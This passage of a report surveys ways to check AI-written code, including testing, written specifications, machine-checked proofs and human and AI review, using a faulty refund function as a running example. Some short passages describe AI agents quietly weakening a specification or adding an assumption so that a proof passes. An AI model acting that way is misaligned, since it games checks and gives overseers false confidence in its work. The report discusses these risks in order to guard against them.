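    assert sum(order.refunds) <= order.amount_paid
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of refunds between 1 and 100 dollars. The test requests each refund, ignores any that the function rejects, and checks the total. Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default. If it picked amounts evenly at random, any two would add up to more than 100 dollars about half the time, so the test would almost certainly expose the defect. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler example that still fails, perhaps refunds of 1 dollar and 100 dollars, which makes the fault easier to understand.

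Whoever writes the test has to think of making several refunds on one order, though not of the specific case of two 60-dollar refunds. A test that made a single random refund each time would never find the fault. The shop also needs a second rule, that the function accepts any refund the remaining balance can cover, because a function that refused every refund would pass this test.

Agents can write property-based tests themselves. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, worked out rules the code was supposed to follow, and tested whether it did. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting.

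One of the real bugs was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted the fix. In another package, a function that should split a collection of data into chunks kept returning the first chunk. A test that puts the chunks back together and compares the result with the original finds this bug immediately.

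Many of the false alarms probably came from rules the developers never intended. For example, the agent reported that LookupDict, an object in the Requests library, didn't behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, which its name suggests it is. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to behave like one. At a 44% false-alarm rate, someone who knows the code has to read every report, and the $5.56 doesn't include their time.

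Newer results are better. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used the same agent with Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash on ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs, but only after the models' training data ended, so the agent found these independently. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three.

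The remaining 68 reports had no answer yet, so the final share of false alarms could be higher. The agent also reruns failing tests and discards those it considers mistaken before reporting, so the three rejections don't include every false alarm it raised.

The rule behind 78% of the tests was in the documentation. This suggests that the method works best where somebody has written down what the software should do. The method also needs behaviour that a test can check. Cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Linux, doesn't show how it has interpreted a line in its schedule, so a test can only check this indirectly. In the refund example, the test works because the order keeps a list of its refunds.

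### Comparing with a trusted program

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their results. If the shop is replacing an old refund system, it can run last year's refund requests through both systems. The old system refuses a second 60-dollar refund on a 100-dollar order and the new one pays it, so the comparison reveals the defect without anyone writing an expected result.

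Both interceptor experiments used this method to find failures. Knight and Leveson compared the students' programs with an older program that had run several million tests in an earlier experiment. Ron and colleagues wrote a new reference program and checked it with 82 tests of its own. All 48 AI-written programs had passed 200 tests, but comparing them with the reference program on a million inputs revealed faults in 21 of them.

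Some differences were not clearly mistakes. A few programs written with Gemini measured an angle in a different but mathematically equivalent way, and rounding gave them a different answer in very close cases. The specification didn't say which way to use. A comparison can therefore produce false alarms even when both programs are reasonable, and a person has to decide whether each difference is a defect, a harmless variation or a fault in the trusted program.

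New features usually have no older program to compare with. A team could ask two agents to write the feature separately and investigate any differences. Writing it twice is much cheaper with agents than it was with human programmers, and the comparison finds mistakes that only one agent makes. But Knight and Leveson questioned treating an answer as correct because two programs agree. Two agents that made the same mistake, such as choosing the wrong circle, would agree every time.

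Sometimes a simpler calculation can replace the older program. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of JAX, a machine-learning library, that checks an averaging function designed for several processors against an ordinary average calculated in NumPy. The shop could similarly add up each customer's refunds from the bank's records, which don't depend on how the agent understood the rule.

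## What do written specifications and mathematical proofs add?

A precise specification can rule out a defect like the double refund before anyone writes code. A mathematical proof can then show that the code follows the specification on every input, including those nobody thought to test. Neither helps much if the specification is wrong or incomplete. There is little controlled evidence that written specifications reduce defects in AI-written code, although developers who use them report that agents behave more reliably. Proofs became far easier to produce in 2026 because AI can now write them, so more of the difficulty is in deciding what to prove.

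### From a vague request to a precise one

A natural way to ask for the shop's new function is "Let staff issue refunds." The faulty function meets this request, but so would one that refunded a million dollars on a 10-dollar order. The team actually gave the agent a better rule, that the function must never return more than the customer paid, but this rule can be read in two ways. The agent applied it to each refund separately, while the team meant it to apply to the whole order. "All refunds on an order together never exceed the amount paid" has only the second meaning, and two 60-dollar refunds on a 100-dollar order would break it.

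The specification must also require every refund to be more than zero. Otherwise, the corrected function, which adds earlier refunds to the new one, would accept a refund of −50 dollars and record a total of −50. If the payment company ignored the negative payment, the customer could then get a refund of 150 dollars, because the order's recorded refunds would add up to exactly 100.

Requirement templates are meant to bring out cases like this. One of the best known is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which offers a few sentence patterns built on words such as "when", "while" and "if". The shop's requirements could look like this:

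- When a member of staff requests a refund, the system shall pay the customer and record the amount on the order.
- If the requested amount is zero or less, then the system shall refuse the refund.
- If the requested amount is more than the amount paid minus all earlier refunds, then the system shall refuse the refund.

The "if" pattern is for unwanted situations, so the template prompts the writer to think of some, but it can't supply the right ones. "If the requested amount is more than the amount paid, then the system shall refuse the refund" follows the EARS template correctly, yet it describes the faulty function. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) makes the same criticism of the templates in current tools, which don't help developers judge whether they have written enough or written it clearly. The framework offers 40 practices instead, and a majority of the 15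 practitioners consulted endorsed each one. One team, for example, writes "must" rather than "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. The endorsements show that practitioners find the advice sensible, but not that it prevents defects.

### Specifying before coding

In spec-driven development, people settle the requirements in writing before the agent starts coding. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro organise the work as a series of documents, usually a specification, then a design or plan, then a list of tasks. At the shop, the agent might draft the three requirements above, and somebody from finance would correct and approve them. The agent would then propose where to store the refunds and work through the tasks. A finance manager can check the requirements without knowing Python, and changing one takes almost no work before the agent starts coding.

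Spec-driven development has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them first saved in 2025 or later. But in a small survey by Stolze and Strässle in late 2025, only six of 50 software professionals used a structured sequence of requirements, design and tasks. One architect they interviewed said that refining specifications takes two-thirds of his time.

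*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a range of ways teams use the specification afterwards. Some use it only to guide the first version of the code and then let the two diverge. Others maintain it alongside the code and use tests to keep the two consistent. In the most extreme approach, developers edit only the specification, and AI regenerates the code from it.

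It seems common for teams to leave a specification unchanged as the code changes. In the student projects studied in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), only 12% of specifications changed after coding began. The coding agent also wrote most of the specifications. Students in eight projects typed 27 requests for one, the shortest of which was "you can write the spec". A specification written from such a short request consists mostly of the agent's guesses, and it protects the team only if somebody reads it closely enough to find the wrong ones.

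Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues also found that many developers put implementation details in their specifications. These details may help the agent, but they go out of date faster than a statement of purpose. For example, the refund rule will probably still be true in five years, but a note about which file contains the function may be wrong within a month.

### Do specifications reduce defects?

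*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specifications refined by people cut errors in AI-written code by up to 50%. That figure is the best result rather than the usual one, and the paper calls this research nascent.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues judge the evidence on specification files to be limited. Most claims come from toolmakers, who have rarely evaluated their tools beyond their own projects. The independent studies listed in the paper include one that covers four projects and one that covers a course with 14 students. A much larger study covers 88,052 pull requests, but it relies on signs such as a linked design document, so it doesn't directly test the use of specification files. In the paper's own interviews, 21 practitioners reported more reliable agents but also more time spent on planning and review. They were not a neutral group, since eight had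 built such tools and all 21 had chosen to work this way.

The experiment by Patel and colleagues described earlier gives the clearest evidence that a missing requirement matters. Agents seldom succeeded on tasks where the original developers had introduced a defect, but they usually succeeded once the researchers told them about it. So current agents can usually follow a requirement if somebody states it. But the researchers knew which requirement was missing because users had already run into the defect. A team writing a specification in advance has to think of the requirement unaided, and none of these studies measures how often writing a specification leads people to do that.

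### How a proof works

If the team states a requirement in a formal language, a computer can check more than individual examples. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) describes how this works with AI. A person supplies a formal specification, the AI produces both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof.

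For the refund function, let P be the amount paid, R the total of earlier refunds and a the amount that staff request. The rule is R ≤ P, and it has to be an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and stays true after every operation. Here is a function that compares each refund with the remaining balance:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    balance = order.amount_paid - sum(order.refunds)
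    if amount <= 0 or amount > balance:
        raise RefundError("Invalid refund amount")
    send_money(order.customer, amount)
    order.refunds.append(amount)
```

A new order has no refunds, so R is 0, and the rule holds because nobody pays a negative amount. If the function refuses a request, R doesn't change and the rule still holds. If it accepts one, it has already checked that a ≤ P − R, so the new total, R + a, is at most R + (P − R) = P. Since the rule holds at the start and no request can break it, it holds after any number of refunds.

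The same argument fails for the original function, which checks only that a ≤ P. That doesn't imply R + a ≤ P. For example, if R = 60, a = 60 and P = 100, then R + a is 120. Anyone who tried to prove the rule would get stuck here, even if they hadn't thought of testing two refunds.

In Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, the central step takes two lines:

```
theorem refund_safe (P R a : Int) (h : a ≤ P - R) : R + a ≤ P := by
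  omega
```

The first line is the statement that for any whole numbers P, R and a, if a is at most P − R, then R + a is at most P. The word `omega` calls a procedure that looks for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks each step of the resulting proof. If somebody replaces `P - R` with `P`, which is the mistake in the original function, the statement becomes false and Lean rejects the file.

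This arrangement suits AI well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the agent can try again. The checker also rejects proofs with gaps, whereas an AI-written test can pass for bad reasons. People don't need to read the proof, but they do need to understand the statement being proved and trust the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly.

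Until recently, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the amount of work it took. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, finds many proofs automatically, but programmers often still have to add hints. A typical hint is a loop invariant, which states a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and most developers have never learned to write one.

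### What AI has proved

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this project, which took a few weeks, with the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years.

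The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. All 123 libraries already had such tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test can show only that the program did not crash on the inputs it tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

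The statements are about compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't make the running program differ from the one the proof covers. They cover only the code that fuzz tests can reach through 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. Each program runs a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. The same library could therefore still crash on another kind of processor or when two threads use it at once.

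OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. During this work, Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, caused the program to write past the end of its allotted memory on certain inputs. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users benefit only once they have the repair.

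The comparison with seL4 needs care because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. A library that always returned the wrong date could have such a proof, and so could the original refund function, which pays out 120 dollars without crashing. At least one of the new proofs is of the stronger kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Proofs do take less work now, but dividing 20 years by a few weeks doesn't show how much less.

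Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging system, come closer to covering what the software is for. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove that Signal's reference code provides some central security guarantees. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the compiled form of the unmodified code. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, which is a lot to check by hand.

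Agents can also write new software together with its proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Tobias Philipp in which a supervised agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The verifier confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* covers a narrower task. AI translated 1,276 items from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were right, and the company says this was 350 times faster than doing it manually.

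### How verified software still fails

The refund proof above assumes that one refund finishes before the next begins. If two members of staff each approve a 60-dollar refund on the same 100-dollar order at the same moment, both copies of the function may read a balance of 100 dollars before either has recorded its refund. Each copy then allows its refund because 60 is less than 100, and the shop pays out 120 dollars. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't cover refunds that overlap.

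A crash can do similar damage. The function sends the money before it records the refund, so if the server stops between those two lines, the customer has the money and the order still shows a full balance. A safer design would update a stored total of refunds for the order before sending the money. The database would handle changes to each order one at a time and reject any total above the amount paid. A crash could then leave a customer without the refund, but customers tend to report that.

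Another weakness is that a proof may not be about the program itself. The two lines of Lean above are about three whole numbers and don't mention the Python function. The engineering blog category.xyz (2026) describes a similar case in blockchain software. Its engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that their rule for reserving part of a sender's balance always leaves enough to pay transaction fees. That proof was about a simplified model of the checks. They proved only later that the real C++ function behaves in the same way as the model.

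Formal models written by AI often differ from the code they are supposed to represent. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark, SysMoBench, in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original paper on the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading AI models, the answers scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the difficulties, but the benchmark isn't theirs.

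An inexact formal model of software can still help find bugs, because a person or a second program can confirm each one in the real code. The same article reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of Anthropic's software and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Inaccuracies in the model matter much more if the team wants to conclude that no bugs remain.

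*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the proved code's surroundings, mostly where it met unproved code.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested several C compilers, including CompCert, which is partly verified. They used differential testing, generating random programs and comparing the results from different compilers. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, but those in CompCert were in parts that its developers had not verified. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case of the verified part mistranslating a program. This is some of the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs, though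 only in the code they cover.

A more recent test followed the same pattern. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an engineer who used Claude to attack a program verified in Lean. The program's own code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the engineer found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every such program relies on and that the proof assumed was correct.

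Critical defects also escaped the proofs in Philipp's 77,700 lines. Cody Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, describes gaps found in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, after a project to verify its core components. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technology, complains that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A buyer learns little from the phrase without knowing which property was proved, which code the proof covers and what assumptions it relies on.

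### Checking a specification that AI wrote

If one agent writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can make the same mistake in all three. The agent that misread the refund rule might formalise it as "no refund is larger than the amount paid". The original function satisfies this rule on every input, so the checker would accept a valid proof, and the shop would still lose money. AI-written tests can repeat the code's mistakes in the same way, but a proof may make the problem worse because people are likely to trust it more than a test.

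A formal statement can also be true only because its condition can never be met. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system translated the step but made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an if-then statement is true when its condition is never met, so the false step became provable.

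At the shop, a less obvious version would be a proof that covers only orders with no earlier refunds. The proof would be valid and the faulty function would pass, but a reader could easily miss the word "earlier" in a list of assumptions. An agent under pressure to finish a proof has a reason to add such an assumption.

Such errors are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The computer accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted statements meant something else. In Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, AI-written specifications sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Using a second model to check specifications is therefore useful but not sufficient.

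The DeepMind team had one agent draft Signal's specifications under human guidance and required other agents to prove the approved version. This stops an agent from weakening a statement it can't prove, but the safeguard still depends on the person who approves the specifications. To make formal statements easier to check, Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, produced an audit document that let readers compare a cryptography paper's theorems in English with their Lean versions.

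Sometimes a trusted statement already exists. When Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Few business rules have an official version, but many codebases have something people already rely on, such as the fuzz tests that supplied the statements for the 123 libraries. Theorem has people check a program that generates specifications for a whole class of tasks, so the human work stays the same however many tasks the AI completes.

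A team without any of these can test the specification itself, much as mutation testing checks a test suite. It can put the double refund back into the function and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. The team can also work through a few orders by hand. Refunds of 60 dollars and then 40 on a 100-dollar order should satisfy the rule, and refunds of 60 and then 60 should break it. The finance manager can say which of these the shop should allow, even though she can't read Lean.

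## What do human and AI code reviewers catch?

Human reviewers catch some defects but miss many others, and much of the value of their work is that it makes the code clearer and helps the team understand it. The best AI reviewer in a large 2026 benchmark found about 72% of known bugs in popular open-source projects, including most of those that people had missed. AI reviewers do worse on company code. In another experiment, they reviewed agents' fixes that had already passed a project's tests, and even in the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong ones. These results are a good reason to have AI review every change, but they don't yet justify removing human reviewers when a mistake would be serious.

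### What human reviewers caught before AI

Code review became a formal discipline in 1976, when Michael Fagan described how IBM inspected its code. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), the process ran from planning and individual preparation through an inspection to rework and follow-up, and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Review today is usually much lighter. One or two colleagues read the change when they have time, leave comments and approve it.

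The best-known advice on the size of a change comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells review software, ran the study and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line as changes grew. It advised teams to review no more than about 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. These limits are rules of thumb, since nobody knew how many defects the changes contained and the study couldn't show what share reviewers had missed. The larger changes may also have included more routine code with fewer defects to find.

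Two later studies at Microsoft cast doubt on how many bugs code review finds. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird reported that developers mainly wanted review to find defects, but that most comments were about style, small improvements or what the code was meant to do, according to Monperrus. Czerwonka and colleagues went further in a 2015 paper titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Monperrus takes "bugs" here to mean deep errors of logic, and adds that both groups of researchers valued review for spreading knowledge through the team.

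Review could still reduce defects, since an author who has to explain a change may find the fault before a reviewer does. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which software with more participation in review had fewer defects after release. This association may not be causal, because teams that review carefully probably test carefully too.

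### How people review agents' changes

Much of the data on human review of AI-written code comes from 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular GitHub projects. Kraishan took the same number from the same dataset. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. The study counted comments, so it missed maintainers who read a change and approved it without commenting.

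The low figures seem to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects where both agents and people opened pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. In the other projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review.

In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Counting human comments therefore exaggerates how much people are evaluating the agents' code.

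More recent data suggest that open-source projects have become less willing to merge agents' work unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the usual rate for pull requests written by humans. Companies may be becoming more willing to skip review, since Faros recorded a 76% rise in pull requests merged without it.

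Human review isn't always independent, though. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests lacked an independent reviewer in this sense. Agents' changes look well supervised if that developer counts as a reviewer, but they get less independent review than human changes if the developer counts as the author. At the shop, the person who asked for the refund function might check it against their own request and overlook the second refund again.

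People may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Reviewers approved the change in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone.

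Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent for good reasons could approve more changes while still inspecting them closely. But an equally careful reviewer would comment less if the agents' code improved during 2025. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

These results are compatible with the fall in unreviewed changes, because projects can review more changes with less effort on each. Human comments on specific lines of agents' code were already brief. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on habituation, found a median of 11 words, and about a quarter of the comments had five words or fewer.

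Kraishan found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, while the other agents' waited one to four hours. Claude Code's changes were also several times larger, which probably discouraged reviewers. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, perhaps because they had built up a backlog.

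Once people engage with them, agents' changes seem to need slightly more discussion than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's changes did, though the overall difference was negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

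None of these figures measures how many defects reviewers caught, because reviewers can catch a serious defect in one short comment or miss it in a long discussion. An experiment with expert developers, which Yang and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring this. Developers who received an AI-written review found more minor issues than those who didn't, but no more serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. They focused on the places the AI review mentioned, which suggests that people should read a change themselves before reading an AI review of it.

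### Why reading speed limits human review

Monperrus reports that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. In an eight-hour day, that is 48 to 72 minutes. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour, within SmartBear's limit, can review 320 to 480 lines in that time.

Suppose each developer used to write 100 lines a day, and a colleague reviewed them in 15 minutes. If an agent raises that to 800 lines, the review takes two hours at the same pace. The team can spend the extra time on review, let changes wait, or read faster and miss more problems. One architect interviewed by Stolze and Strässle said he takes three to four times as long to review an agent's implementation as the agent takes to produce it.

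Splitting an 800-line pull request into eight of 100 lines lets a reviewer finish each one while still concentrating, reject one without holding up the rest, and spend more time on the difficult one. But the reviewer still has to read 800 lines, and a defect in how two of the changes interact may be harder to see. Reviewing less code would require the agent to write less, so it also helps to ask whether it needed all 800 lines.

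If the agent explains the purpose of a change, the reviewer doesn't have to work it out from the code. For the refund function, the agent could write: "Lets staff issue refunds. All refunds on an order together must not exceed the amount paid. Tested with one refund below the limit and one above it." A reviewer can then see that the tests don't check the total of several refunds on one order. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with better-structured descriptions, although those changes may also have been simpler or better written.

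A confidently worded description can also mislead reviewers. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, from the browser-testing project Selenium, the description and a code comment both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. Every AI model that reviewed the change approved the faulty condition. People can make the same mistake if they treat the description as evidence of what the code does.

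Many reviewers also want a person to take responsibility for the change. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found few absolute rules. Respondents didn't reject pull requests just because AI had written them, but they were more willing to spend time on one that had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond passing automated checks. They also looked for someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

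Many open-source projects have made this a rule. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, which found AI policies in 118 of them. Most of these policies allowed AI help, and 74% required human involvement. An accountable author can review the code first, remove what nobody needs and explain the rest, which leaves less work for the maintainer. But the survey and the policies show what people want, not whether accountability reduces defects.

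### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

The most informative test so far is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues built from 1,000 real bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, while the other half were merged and discovered later. For each bug, an AI reviewer received the original pull request and the code as it stood at the time, without being told that anything was wrong. The reviewer counted as finding the bug if one of its five most important comments described it.

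The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of the ones they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

| Who reviewed the change | Bugs people caught in review (500) | Bugs people missed (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 398 | 321 | 719 |
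| Both | 500 | 321 | 821 |

The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of bug, so the human total doesn't measure skill. The sample also excludes bugs that nobody has ever found. Comparisons within the columns are more useful. On these bugs, adding the AI reviewer to the human reviewers would have caught 321 more, while replacing the human reviewers with the AI would have missed 102 that they caught.

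AI reviewers are also less effective on large changes. In the study's statistical model, the odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% when a change was one standard deviation larger than average on a logarithmic scale. If the chance of finding a bug in an average change is 70%, it drops to about 58% in the larger one. Changes that mixed several kinds of work, such as source code, tests and settings, were also harder to review.

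Whether the bug was visible in the changed lines mattered even more. The odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times those of finding one that required knowledge of other files, the project's rules or how the program behaves at runtime. This partly explains why the models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further bugs from two large company codebases. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Private code is also less likely to be in the models' training data.

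When the reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. The leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their attempts and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps ran code. Running code sometimes helped a great deal. On a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

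Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a coding agent, and they tested the models in Microsoft's tool. But the bugs come from real project histories, so this is better evidence than examples chosen by a vendor. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, while the benchmark had one known bug per change, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

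Results on artificial examples can be far too optimistic. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and scored them with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of bugs found and the share of comments that are correct. The score was 0.847 on artificial samples but 0.066 on real pull requests. The models found almost none of the code that made too many database queries. Some of the drop may be due to the answer key, because correct comments can count as false alarms if the key doesn't list the problem.

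### Can an AI reviewer block bad changes?

Review comments can help a person, but a team that wants AI to block bad changes before they are merged needs it to accept or reject each one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on this decision, using 90 fixes that agents had written for Django and that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classified 55 fixes as wrong and 35 as correct, based on the stronger tests from SWE-ABS, described earlier, and their own check of every case. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each fix at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

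| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

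The models seldom rejected correct fixes, but all of them accepted many wrong ones. If one fix in six were wrong, about the rate for Django in the SWE-ABS results, 83% would be correct without a reviewer, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort. That gain is worth 12 cents, but about one accepted fix in 11 would still be wrong.

These defects were harder to catch than most, since each had already survived a set of tests. Some may not have been defects, because an AI model that later checked the 55 wrong fixes judged that in 32 of them, the bug report didn't ask for the behaviour that the stronger tests required. It considered the requirement clear in only six. The reviewers may have been right to accept some of the 32. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps.

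Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review as a gate. However, the results give little support to such gates, and the researchers registered their plan for the Opus tests before running them.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the opposite weakness in several older models, including GPT-4o. They often rejected correct solutions to short programming exercises, and did so more when the instructions were elaborate. A team that changes its model or its instructions should therefore retest its AI reviewer, ideally on old code changes whose faults are known.

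### Missing context and shared mistakes

An AI reviewer has a good chance of spotting the double refund, because everything it needs is in the function. The code records earlier refunds but never uses them. But if the shop's policy lets staff refund gift-card purchases only to another gift card, nothing in the code would reveal a violation.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with planted bugs of this kind, each using five Python functions. One function recommended aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Another estimated an interest rate between two known points by the wrong method. In all five reviews of that function, the AI objected to an assumption about sorting and declared the method correct.

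The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the bug relied on unwritten rules. A panel of four models from three families showed the same pattern. The sample was only five functions, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern makes sense, because a second model can't supply a rule that neither model has been given.

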